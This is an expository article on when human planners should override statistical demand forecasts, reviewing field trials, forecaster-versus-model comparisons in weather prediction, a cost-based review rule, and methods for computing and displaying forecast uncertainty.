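Studies are hard to compare because each research team chose its own measures. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to the public data from six studies, which covered about 147,000 forecasts. Overrides typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half the items. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes typically improved it, particularly when they were large. In an article on the same six datasets, Fildes and colleagues report that smaller changes had smaller effects, which the rule above makes almost inevitable.

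"Just over half" is a share of items here, while the grocery retailer's 50% is a share of individual overrides. An item's forecasts can improve overall even if most of its overrides did harm, provided the helpful ones were large enough, so the two figures agree partly by luck.

The results also vary widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give ranges of 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias and 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added. These are most likely shares of items, which would mean that overrides improved forecast value added for more than four in five items in one dataset and fewer than one in five in another. They also report that planners adjusted over 56% of forecasts upwards. If that means 56% of all forecasts, the total override rate would be even higher, because planners also adjust some forecasts downwards.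 But about 55% of the changes at the four companies were upward, so the figure may cover only the changed forecasts and is not a reliable estimate of how often planners intervene.

In all three studies, downward changes did better than upward ones. The results for large increases were less consistent. In the four companies, larger increases were in the right direction more often than small ones, but at the grocery retailer they were often inaccurate. A likely reason is that a big increase at a manufacturer often reflected a promotion that the model had missed, while the grocer's model had already added the extra sales. None of the studies tested this directly. In a 2013 study summarised by Fahimnia and colleagues, Trapero and colleagues found that changes for promotions at another manufacturer could improve accuracy but were frequently too large.

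### Why lowering a forecast tends to work better

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the success of large changes to the nerve they require. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information. They may make a small change just to hedge against a rumour. This applies to both increases and decreases, but probably more strongly to decreases, because a planner who lowers a forecast may have to defend the decision alone, whereas the marketing department will support one who raises it before a promotion.

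Planners are also more cautious when they lower forecasts than when they raise them. At the manufacturers, the median decrease was 13.8% of the model forecast and the median increase was 20.2%. Of the decreases, 46.5% moved the forecast toward the actual outcome without overshooting it, which guaranteed a smaller error, compared with 33.6% of the increases. Decreases are also limited to 100% of the forecast, while increases have no upper limit.

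Part of the contrast arises because percentage errors are measured against actual sales. If a company forecasts 150 units and sells 50, the error is 200% of sales. If it forecasts 50 and sells 150, the same miss of 100 units is only 67%. An excessive increase therefore raises the average percentage error more than an equally excessive decrease. This cannot be the whole explanation, because increases were also in the wrong direction more often, and that count does not depend on percentage errors.

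Another reason for caution about decreases is that a low forecast can cause low sales. Suppose customers want 100 units, the model forecasts 100, and the planner cuts this to 60. The store stocks 70 and sells all of them. Her change reduced the error from 30 to 10 when measured against the logged sales, but increased it from 0 to 40 when measured against true demand. An auditor who doesn't exclude stockouts will therefore count her change as an improvement.

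### Why planners override

A log records what planners did. Researchers have to infer why from interviews, from watching planners at work, or from the pattern of errors, and these sources are not equally good evidence.

Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners raise forecasts too far because people tend to expect good results from a promotion or a price cut. Even if planners' estimates were right on average, random errors would cause some overshooting, because planners would raise forecasts most when their estimates happened to be too high and lower them most when their estimates happened to be too low. But random errors would cause equal overshooting in both directions, and the manufacturers' planners overshot by 9.4% upwards and only 2.2% downwards. Optimism could explain the difference, and so could the pressure of the service-level targets described earlier. If the planners were optimistic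 in general, most of the forecasts they lowered would still have been too high, but fewer than half were. People don't always expect too much of promotions either. In a laboratory study by De Baets and Harvey, which Fahimnia and colleagues cite, they forecast too little during promotions and too much in ordinary periods.

There is better evidence that colleagues influence the forecast, though they do not always raise it. The working paper cites a study of product managers at a multinational in which 92% thought that organisational politics affected their forecasts, but the study did not explore in which direction. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, as Fahimnia and colleagues report it, 63.9% of forecasters considered forecasting too low the more costly mistake. Yet in a 1994 survey of American companies, 70.4% preferred to forecast too low. Sales staff attended the four companies' meetings,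 and the researchers suspect that the sales staff's enthusiasm inflated the forecasts. To confirm this, researchers would have to record what the planner proposed before the meeting and entered after it.

Reaction to the last error is the best documented motive for overrides. The researchers watched review meetings in which managers studied the latest movements in the sales graph and often ignored earlier data, and summary screens drew attention to recent large errors. The retail staff studied by McKinley and colleagues also reacted to the model's errors. Such reactions sometimes help. In the four companies, overrides that followed the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, while overrides against the movement made little difference. The researchers guess that whatever prompted the helpful overrides had already begun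 to affect sales.

Only an anecdote and a suspicion support the idea that people change forecasts to show they are active. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and accept the later ones as they are. The researchers also noticed many tiny changes and suspected that forecasters made them to prove they were doing their job. The temptation might arise at the pharmaceutical company, which held 17 review meetings a month and spent about 80 hours of staff time on them. A company could test the idea with little effort by logging the order in which a meeting reviews the items. If people change more forecasts early in the meeting even when the order is random, the items themselves are not the reason.

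Planners may also wrongly believe that the model ignores promotions or seasons. The grocery retailer's overrides are consistent with this belief, because they repeated effects of discounts and weather that the forecast already included. But the researchers observed only the double counting, and a planner might know that the system includes the discount and think it has underestimated the effect. Fahimnia and colleagues report some support for misunderstanding from a study by Sroginis and colleagues, in which forecasters working with promotional models often misinterpreted the information and made excessive changes. Planners at the four companies had more reason to distrust the model, because nobody had tuned the software's methods and repeating the last sales figure was often more accurate.

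The 2025 reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and its authors conclude that they appeared to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues. This is awkward for the usual justification of overrides, but it does not show that planners have no private information. If they also change many forecasts for bad reasons, the useful changes will be hard to find in a log without stated reasons. (The paper also tested a statistical correction for biased overrides, with good results.)

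### What a log cannot establish

A log of past overrides allows a fair comparison of forecasts with and without the override for the same item and week. It cannot show what would happen if planners changed other forecasts, because planners choose where to intervene. Large decreases, for example, may succeed because planners make them only when they are sure. If a manager saw the results and told her staff to make more large decreases, they would make them for weaker reasons, and the advantage could vanish. Banning small increases could also fail to help if planners respond by making larger ones. A company needs a randomised trial to find out what such a rule would do.

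At the manufacturers, the model's median error on forecasts that planners left unchanged was only 13.6%, lower than on those they changed, so leaving most of them alone was reasonable. But the average error was 60.5%, so some of the unchanged forecasts were badly wrong. The log doesn't show whether planners could have known which ones.

These results also do not cover every kind of forecast, because the study of the four companies looked only one period ahead and left out items that sold fewer than 10 units. The horizon seems to matter. In the field trial described earlier, Revilla and colleagues found that people complemented machine-learning forecasts best over long horizons with low uncertainty, and were least likely to help over short horizons with high uncertainty. Another study that Fahimnia and colleagues cite found that as the point of sale approached, overrides became larger and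 more often raised the forecast, but did not become consistently more accurate.

The data also predate planners' use of pretrained time-series models. The four companies' data come from 2003 to 2005 and the grocery retailer's from 2019. A better model leaves smaller errors to correct, so a 20% increase that would have helped in 2004 may now overshoot by more than the error it was meant to correct. A company with a new system therefore has to repeat the audit on overrides made since the change, even if its old log is much longer.

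## Choosing which forecasts a person should review

An audit shows where past overrides have helped, but the company still has to decide which of next week's forecasts a planner should review. Reviewing 10,000 forecasts at one minute each takes 167 hours, more than four working weeks. Review can also make good forecasts worse. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 units, and a planner with no useful information to add makes random adjustments with a standard deviation of 10. The final forecasts' errors then have a standard deviation of about 18, the square root of 15² + 10².

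A review is worth doing when

expected reduction in error × cost of each unit of error > cost of the planner's time.

The expected reduction in forecast error from a review depends mainly on whether the planner is likely to have information the model lacks. If she is more likely to add noise, review can be expected to increase the error. The cost of an error also depends on the item. Three field trials give some idea of when review is worthwhile, though their results differ for new products.

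### Overriding the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report an experiment at a car-parts chain where an inventory algorithm used demand forecasts to decide which stores should stock each item. The chain's merchants (the buyers who manage its product range) could override the forecasts for one group of items before the algorithm used them, while the algorithm used the original forecasts for the other group. The trial covered 17,476 items, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. The overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

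Most of that gain came from a small part of the product range. In the web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank the items by gross margin (unit sales times margin per unit) in the year before the trial. The table shows how much overrides added to profit in each tenth of the items, measured in standard deviations of profit. A gain or loss smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be chance.

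| Tenth of items, by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Profit gain from overrides | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 61.7% | +0.495 | 0.148 |
| 2nd | 21.0% | +0.233 | 0.047 |
| 3rd | 8.5% | +0.071 | 0.027 |
| 4th | 3.7% | +0.018 | 0.015 |
| 5th | 1.2% | +0.002 | 0.007 |
| 6th | 1.3% | −0.003 | 0.021 |
| 7th | 1.5% | −0.041 | 0.014 |
| 8th | 0.7% | −0.026 | 0.012 |
| 9th | 0.4% | −0.006 | 0.003 |
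| Lowest | 0.2% | +0.004 | 0.003 |

The gains and losses add up to 0.748, of which the top two tenths contribute 0.728, or 97%. The top three contribute 107%, because overrides lost money overall in the other seven. Automation did better in the seventh and eighth tenths and probably in the ninth. If the chain had reviewed only the top fifth of its items, it would have kept nearly all of the gain and saved the merchants four-fifths of the work. The 97% is imprecise because the true gain in the highest tenth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranking uses the previous year's margins, so a company can calculate it before deciding what to review.

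The same improvement in a forecast earns more money on a valuable item, but that cannot be the full explanation, because forecast accuracy followed the same pattern. In the half of the range with higher margins, overrides reduced the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) from 2.55 to 1.81. In the other half, the error was higher with overrides (2.69 against 2.18), although chance could explain that difference.

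Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin items and 79% of low-margin ones, so a company can't rely on its planners to limit themselves to the forecasts that deserve their time. The changes seem to have been better where more money was at stake, which fits the researchers' view that a high margin motivates merchants to think harder.

Overrides were also more profitable for items from large suppliers, and the researchers associate this with merchants' ability to obtain information. These overrides did not measurably improve forecast accuracy, so a company that chose forecasts for review only by the expected gain in accuracy could miss some profitable overrides.

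### Overriding the decision

An earlier trial had produced the opposite average result. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77%. An algorithm chose underperforming products to remove from stores, and merchants could veto its choices. They did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, a George Mason University article about the trial. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months, during which the retailer followed the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others that the researchers had selected at random.

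The merchants in 2020 overrode a decision, whereas those in 2025 overrode the forecast behind it. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a store will sell one alternator of a certain type next year and recommends removing it, but the supplier has told the merchant that the store could sell two. If she changes the forecast to two, the algorithm can still recommend removing the alternator if two sales do not justify the shelf space. If she vetoes the removal, the alternator stays, however small the expected sales. She also cannot use a veto to remove a poor product that the algorithm recommends keeping.

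This may explain why one trial found a loss and the other a gain, but neither trial compared the two kinds of override. The trials also used different algorithms and divided the stores or items in different ways.

The two papers seem to report separate experiments. The first randomised by store and the second apparently by item, the numbers of products differ, and *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* cites the 2020 paper as earlier work. Both experiments may still have taken place at the same company, because George Mason University reported that the researchers were planning further experiments with the first retailer. If so, the trials are evidence about one firm in an unusual trade, where demand for each car part is low and a customer whose car will not start buys elsewhere if the part is out of stock.

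Both trials found that merchants did best with growth-stage products, which are fairly new to the market. In the 2020 trial, their vetoes raised profit on these products by more than 23% but lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. In the 2025 trial, overrides cut the mean squared error for growth products from 5.98 to 2.35 and left it almost unchanged for established ones. The size of that improvement is uncertain because only 521 of the items were growth products.

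The merchants had a good source of private information about new parts in their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealer, who orders parts from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are failing years before a retailer has a sales history for them. Merchants said in interviews that they discussed this with suppliers all the time.

### New products without inside information

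Revilla and colleagues found the opposite for new products in their three-arm trial at the consumer goods supplier whose six-step process appeared earlier. The supplier randomly assigned 1,888 items to the three degrees of human involvement and kept each item in its group for 50 weeks. To limit the extra work for its 15 forecasters, it capped the number of items they could adjust at every step. This left 873 items under automation, 746 under adjustable automation and 269 under augmentation.

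The researchers counted a product as new, and its demand as uncertain, if it had been on sale for less than six months. The table shows their estimates of average error as a percentage of actual demand, adjusted for differences in price, turnover and product type.

| | No involvement (automation) | Involvement at two steps (adjustable automation) | Involvement at all six steps (augmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
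| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For new products, human involvement at all six steps more than doubled the error at both horizons. For established products, the best degree of involvement depended on the horizon. For forecasts two weeks ahead, changes at two steps helped, but involvement at all six gave about the same error as automation. For forecasts thirteen weeks ahead, involvement at all six steps halved the error. The researchers suggest that forecasters with only a few weeks of sales data mistake noise for a trend, while those with a long history can recognise a real change in demand. They also suggest that forecasters working over a long horizon pay more attention to the average level of sales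 than to the latest movement.

These figures need caution because the researchers analysed only the last of 50 weeks, in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the other weeks might have looked different. About 27% of the items were new, so if the groups were similar, the augmentation results for new products come from only about 70 items. It is also unclear whether the paper's 13-week measure is an error or the ratio of forecast to demand. If it is a ratio, a perfect score is 100% rather than zero, but augmentation would still come closest to it for established products, at 78%, and be furthest from it for new ones, at 223%.

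The trials conflict less than they seem to if new products are worth reviewing only when somebody knows something about them that the model doesn't. The car parts merchants could ask suppliers who had already seen the parts fail. The forecasters in this trial worked for the supplier, so they had no better-informed supplier to ask, and the model already received the retailer's demand signals and the scheduled promotions. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a company can still ask who might know more about a new item than the model does.

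### When the model improves

Weather services have compared forecasters with models for decades. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined that US government center's forecasts of at least an inch of rain in a day. It used the threat score, which takes all the places where that much rain was forecast or fell and gives the share where it was both forecast and fell. For the first day ahead, forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. At its long-term rate of improvement, one of the American models would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters.

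But the forecasters did not beat an automated forecast that combined many model runs and corrected their biases. Timing may partly explain this difference. The forecasters issued their overnight forecast five hours after output from one American model arrived, and could use observations made in between. The combined forecast was ready only an hour before theirs, so they had little newer information to add.

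The forecasters generally improved temperature forecasts substantially when they changed a statistically corrected model forecast by 8°F or more. This resembles the result for large downward adjustments at the manufacturers discussed earlier.

Machine-learning models have since made it harder for forecasters to add accuracy. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the centre's official forecasts, which people prepare using many models, with the models themselves. For Atlantic storm tracks, the official forecasts beat every model except Google DeepMind's, which was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The forecasters would have done slightly better at those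 ranges by copying DeepMind's model, but nobody could have been sure of that at the start of its first season.

DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead into a second season. Its average track error across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026 was lower than that of the official forecast and all other public models, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The National Weather Service still asks the public to focus on the official forecast because it considers that forecast more skilful and consistent over many storms than any individual model. The claim about skill is hard to reconcile with the track results, but the claim about consistency has more support. From 2023 to 2025, official track forecasts changed less from one issue to the next than those of the main models they were compared with,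 which makes planning easier.

Forecasters kept more of an advantage in predicting how strong a storm will become. In the Atlantic in 2025, their intensity forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about as good as DeepMind's at other lead times. Forecasters were also better than the models at detecting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so most of the evidence concerns older models.

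Forecasters' written reasoning may contain information that a model can use. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) trained models on 13 numerical measurements of each storm, with and without the discussions that the hurricane centre's forecasters publish. Adding the text reduced the average error of 24-hour wind forecasts by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. Some of this gain may not come from human judgement, because the discussions also describe the output of other models, and forecasters issue them at least three hours after the measurements. The researchers therefore warn against reading the result as an improvement in live forecasting.

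An organisation can also use human review to judge a model before relying on it. *AICON* (2026) describes how forecasters have compared a machine-learning weather model with established ones in daily practice since September 2025, looking at selected fields and weather events. They aim to find the model's strengths and limitations before full deployment, so they do not need to correct each forecast.

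A demand planning team can expect a similar change when its company replaces a simple model with a good one, and should then have fewer forecasts to review. The team should compare its final forecasts with the best automated forecasts it could have used, since beating weak ones does not justify the work of reviewing them.

### A review rule

The trials suggest a rule that a company could start with and revise as its own records accumulate:

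1. Planners list the events they know are missing from the model's data, and the system finds the forecasts those events affect. Planners review each of these if the likely gain exceeds the cost of their time.
2. If there is no such event, they review established items in the top fifth by gross margin, starting with the longest horizons.
3. For a new item, they first ask a supplier or colleague who might know more. If nobody has anything specific to add, they keep the model forecast.
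4. They leave the other forecasts alone, except for a small random sample that they review to check whether the rule still works.

Listing events first means planners don't have to open every forecast to check whether they know something about it. One entry for a street festival can identify all the affected items in the nearby store. The preference for long horizons is the weakest part of the rule because it is based on only one week of one trial.

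The table applies the rule to four invented items in one shop. A review takes a few minutes and costs $4 in staff time. For simplicity, each unit of error costs the item's margin, although an unsold chair usually costs less than a lost sale. The company would estimate the expected reduction in error from its records of similar overrides.

| | Espresso machine | Air fryer | Folding chair | Dishcloth |
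|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin per unit | $60 | $40 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Time on sale | 3 years | 2 months | 5 years | 4 years |
| Forecast horizon | 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Known event missing from the data | None | None | Street festival | None |
| Expected reduction in error | 0.5 units | −0.3 units | 12 units | 2 units |
| Value of the review, less $4 | +$26 | −$16 | +$56 | −$3 |
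| Decision | Review | Ask the supplier first | Review | Leave alone |

The folding chair benefits most from a review because the planner knows about the festival, but a rule based on margin alone would have excluded it because its margin is low. In an ordinary fortnight, she might remove 0.2 units of error, worth $1, so she should leave the forecast alone. The espresso machine is worth reviewing even without an event because half a unit of error costs $30.

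The air fryer is the hardest case because its high margin favours review, but a planner with only two months of sales to study is more likely to add error than remove it. So she asks the supplier and learns that a television programme will feature the air fryer on Saturday. If this information is likely to remove 2 units of error, the review is now worth $76.

Reviewing a dishcloth forecast is not worthwhile if it costs $4 and saves $1. But a planner may be able to adjust one forecast for a whole region instead of one for each shop. If the same $4 review removed 2 units of error in each of 100 shops, it would save $100 and be worth doing.

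## Showing how uncertain a forecast is

A planner needs to know how far actual sales could plausibly differ from the forecast. A gap of 20 units between her estimate and the model's needs an explanation if sales usually land within 5 units of the forecast, but not if they often miss it by 40. According to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, knowing whether to use a single number, an interval or a whole distribution is especially important when a company has a service-level target to meet.

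### How a system obtains quantiles

The simplest method takes the standard deviation of the model's past errors and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If the forecast is 100 units and the standard deviation is 20, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, from about 74 to 126. The method suits steady products better than ones that sell three units in most weeks and forty during a promotion. The errors must come from weeks the model was not trained on, because a model fits its training data too closely. They must also come from forecasts made equally far ahead, since errors from one-week-ahead forecasts usually give too narrow an interval for a forecast thirteen weeks ahead.

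Some models estimate quantiles directly. LightGBM, the tree-based method HP uses, can learn a 90% quantile instead of a central estimate if developers change the penalty it minimises in training.

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any model's forecast, using only the ranking of past errors. In outline:

1. The company holds back some weeks, say 19, that the model did not learn from, and has the model forecast each one.
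2. It sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign.
3. For an 80% interval it takes the error at position (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, counting from the smallest. Suppose this is 24 units.
4. It adds and subtracts 24 from the next forecast, so a forecast of 100 gets an interval of 76 to 124.

If next week resembles the 19 weeks, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 16 is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve.

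New forecast errors can easily stop resembling the old ones, for example when a competitor opens across the road, and the company then has to recalculate the intervals from recent weeks. The 80% is also an average over all weeks. Suppose one week in ten has a promotion. The intervals could contain sales in 84% of ordinary weeks and 44% of promotion weeks and still reach 80% overall. A planner who looks mainly at promotions would then be using intervals that miss actual sales more than half the time.

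### Checking coverage and pinball loss

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, they mislead the planner even if the chart is well drawn, because she expects a miss in one week out of five and gets misses in two out of five.

Coverage is hard to judge for a single item because of chance. Over 50 weeks, correct 80% intervals should contain about 40 outcomes, but chance could easily produce anything from 35 to 45. An auditor can pool many items, but a heatwave affects all the drinks at once, so the pooled weeks provide less evidence than the same number of independent weeks. The auditor should also count misses above and below the interval separately. If demand is above an 80% interval 20% of the time and never below it, the coverage is correct but the shop is left short of stock.

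Coverage also takes no account of width. A system could give an interval from zero to a million in four weeks out of five, an absurdly narrow one in the fifth, and score 80%. Pinball loss avoids this by penalising distance. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile), a quantile forecast q and an outcome y:

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

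If the 90% quantile is 105 and the store sells 100, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the store sells 115, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A lower loss is better. At the 50% quantile, the loss is half the absolute error.

Suppose two systems forecast the 90% quantile of demand for ten weeks. For each system, demand is below the quantile in nine weeks and 10 units above it in the other. The first system's quantiles are 5 units above demand in the nine weeks, so its total loss is 9 × 0.5 + 9 = 13.5. The second's are 30 units above, so its total loss is 9 × 3 + 9 = 36. Both systems have the same coverage, but a company that stocked to the second system's quantiles would hold more unneeded stock.

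A system cannot lower its expected loss by reporting quantiles that are higher or lower than its actual estimates. Raising the forecast q of the τ quantile by one unit adds 1 − τ to the loss when the outcome is below q and subtracts τ when it is above. These changes cancel on average when the probability of an outcome below q is τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

### From a distribution to an order

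A shop faces the same balance when it decides how much to stock. Suppose weekly demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit the shop is short costs $6, and each surplus unit costs $2. One more unit saves $6 if a customer wants it and costs $2 if nobody does, so the shop should keep adding units until

6 × probability of selling the extra unit = 2 × probability of not selling it.

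This happens when the probability that demand stays below the order is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75%. The 75% quantile is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, at 100 + 13.5, or about 113 units.

The same figures show the cost of counting the margin twice, which happens when the planner enters 113 as her forecast and the ordering software adds another 13.5.

| Units stocked | How the shop arrived at the number | Chance of enough stock | Expected cost per week |
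|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Forecast without a margin | 50% | $64 |
| 113 | Forecast plus one margin | 75% | $51 |
| 127 | Forecast plus two margins | 91% | $61 |

Adding the margin twice loses most of what the shop gained by adding it once. The loss can be larger if the software estimates the margin in a way that counts the planner's caution as uncertainty. For example, if it uses the average squared error of past final forecasts, a constant excess of 13.5 units raises the apparent standard deviation from 20 to 24. The margin then grows to 16, and the shop stocks about 130.

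Weekly quantiles also can't be added to get the quantile for a longer period. If an order has to last four weeks and demand is independent from week to week, high and low weeks partly cancel out. The standard deviation of total demand is then 40, not the 80 obtained by adding the weekly standard deviations. The 75% quantile of the total is 427, while adding the four weekly quantiles of 113.5 gives 454.

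### Service-level anchoring

Planners add this margin even when told not to, as described in the first section. Fahimnia, Arvan and colleagues (2023), in *A hidden anchor*, found the effect in practitioners as well as students, and used experiments to trace it to the service level rather than to another number on the screen.

The 2024 experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues shows how large the effect is. Each participant saw four 30-week sales histories with the promotions marked and forecast the week after each. They were paid between $5 and $15, depending on their accuracy. Some participants saw no service level, some saw a target of 85% and some saw 98.5%. (The paper gives the number of participants as 313 in one place and 368 in another, and the group sizes add up to 368.) The table shows how far the average forecast was above or below a benchmark calculated from past sales.

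| Target shown | Nine-month shelf life, ordinary week | Nine-month shelf life, promotion | One-day shelf life, ordinary week | One-day shelf life, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |

The 85% row does not fit the simplest account of anchoring. If a target drew people's attention to the matching point in the distribution of sales, 85% would also raise forecasts, because it is well above the middle, but three of the row's four averages are negative. In this industry 85% is the lowest target the researchers had come across, so participants may have read it as a sign of a weak retailer. The researchers similarly suggest that participants may have expected promotions to fail at a retailer with low targets.

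People with one to five years in the industry showed more of the bias than people with none, while those with more than five years did about as well as new graduates.

The bias is modest. In the order example, raising the forecast by 7% would increase the order from 113 to about 121 and the expected cost from $51 to $54 a week. That is a much smaller loss than from adding the full margin twice, but it recurs on every item whose target the planner can see. Leaving the target off the forecasting screen would be easy to try.

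### Four ways to show the same distribution

A system with good quantiles still has to present them. The table uses the demand from the order example, where the planner wants the 75% quantile.

| Display | What the planner sees | How she finds the 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bar | A line from 74 to 126 with a mark at 100 | She estimates a point between the mark and the upper end |
| Fan chart | Shaded bands, such as 50% and 80%, that usually widen over the coming weeks | She reads the upper edge of the 50% band |
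| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, stacked where sales are most likely | She counts five dots from the right |
| Verbal statement | "There is a 75% chance that sales will be 113 or lower" | She reads it, but learns no other quantile |

A verbal statement of probability needs to include the number, because people interpret a phrase like "very likely" differently, and the same person may interpret it differently depending on the context.

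The quantile dotplot comes from research on bus timetables. In *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), people's estimates of probabilities varied about 1.15 times less with dotplots than with density plots, the smooth curves most textbooks use. The gain is small, and people who read probabilities better do not necessarily make better decisions.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested the decisions people made with different forecast displays. They recruited 408 people online, who each decided when to arrive at a bus stop in up to 40 rounds. Participants earned coins for time at home or at their destination and lost coins for waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they arrived late. After each round they saw when the bus came. Nine groups saw some form of uncertainty, and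 a tenth saw only the most likely arrival time. To remove luck from the scores, the researchers calculated what each choice would earn on average and divided it by the earnings of the best possible choice.

With 50-dot plots, people's choices were worth 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with the single time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Each person's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the single time. Cumulative plots, which showed the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public found them confusing. Interval bars and density curves helped less.

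Text statements that gave a time with a 99% or 60% chance of catching the bus worked almost as well as 20-dot plots, but statements at 85% were little better than showing no uncertainty. The researchers think that people treated 85% as near certainty. They don't recommend 99% or 60% for other tasks, because a single stated probability only suits decisions with particular costs. A planner ordering both milk and tinned soup has the same difficulty, because she needs a different quantile for each.

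The task was easier than planning in several ways. The displays showed the actual distribution from which the researchers drew the arrival times, so coverage was perfect. Costs never changed. Participants saw each outcome seconds after choosing, while a planner who reviews one item weekly waits more than nine months for 40 outcomes.

### Probabilities, advice and trust

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) used a task with costs closer to those of stock planning. Students managed a road maintenance company through 120 winter nights. Treating the roads with salt cost $1,000, and leaving them untreated cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. By the reasoning in the order example, they should have treated the roads whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%.

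Every participant saw a forecast temperature. One group saw only this, another also saw advice on whether to salt, and two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first.

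| Shown with the temperature | Avoidable cost per night, smaller errors | Avoidable cost per night, larger errors | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Chance as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Chance as days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, and larger forecast errors harmed their decisions less. A forecast of 34°F looks wrong if the temperature falls to 30°F overnight, but much less so if it also gave a 30% chance of freezing.

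But the benefit depended on which forecasts the students saw first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. This resembles what happened in the aversion experiments when people saw a model err. It suggests that a company should not start by showing intervals for its most erratic items.

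Students who could see the probabilities still made one kind of mistake. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, they treated the roads less often than students who could not see it, apparently because a 20% chance looked too small to act on, despite the $6,000 penalty. When LeClerc asked about strategy, only 2 of the 155 students who saw probabilities mentioned comparing the chance of freezing with the costs.

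Advice based on the 17% rule did not, on its own, significantly improve decisions or trust. In a second experiment, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice made no measurable difference to either, although students with advice made fewer errors close to the threshold. In a third, students saw both the advice and the probability of freezing. Their decisions cost an average of $1,034 to $1,054 a night, against $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc takes this as support for combining the two, but no group saw the probability alone, so the gain may have come entirely from the probability.

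### Why intervals failed in production planning

Showing uncertainty does not always improve decisions. In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) asked participants how much of each product to make for the following week. Making too little cost either twice or half as much per unit as making too much. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve decisions, and participants who saw them responded less appropriately to the difference in costs.

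A likely reason is that neither interval marks the best quantity, and few people could work it out by eye. When a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the best quantity is the 67% quantile. If demand is normally distributed, this is 64% of the way from the middle of a 50% interval to its upper end, but only 22% of the way in a 95% interval. By contrast, the chance of freezing was the exact number the road managers needed, and people at the bus stop could count dots up to whatever risk they would accept. Practice may also matter, since the bus riders' decisions improved over their 40 rounds.

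Goodwin and his co-authors found that applying a simple rule of thumb to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions. A forecast support system that has the cost data can do better by marking the required quantile on the screen, as long as it labels the number as a quantity to stock.

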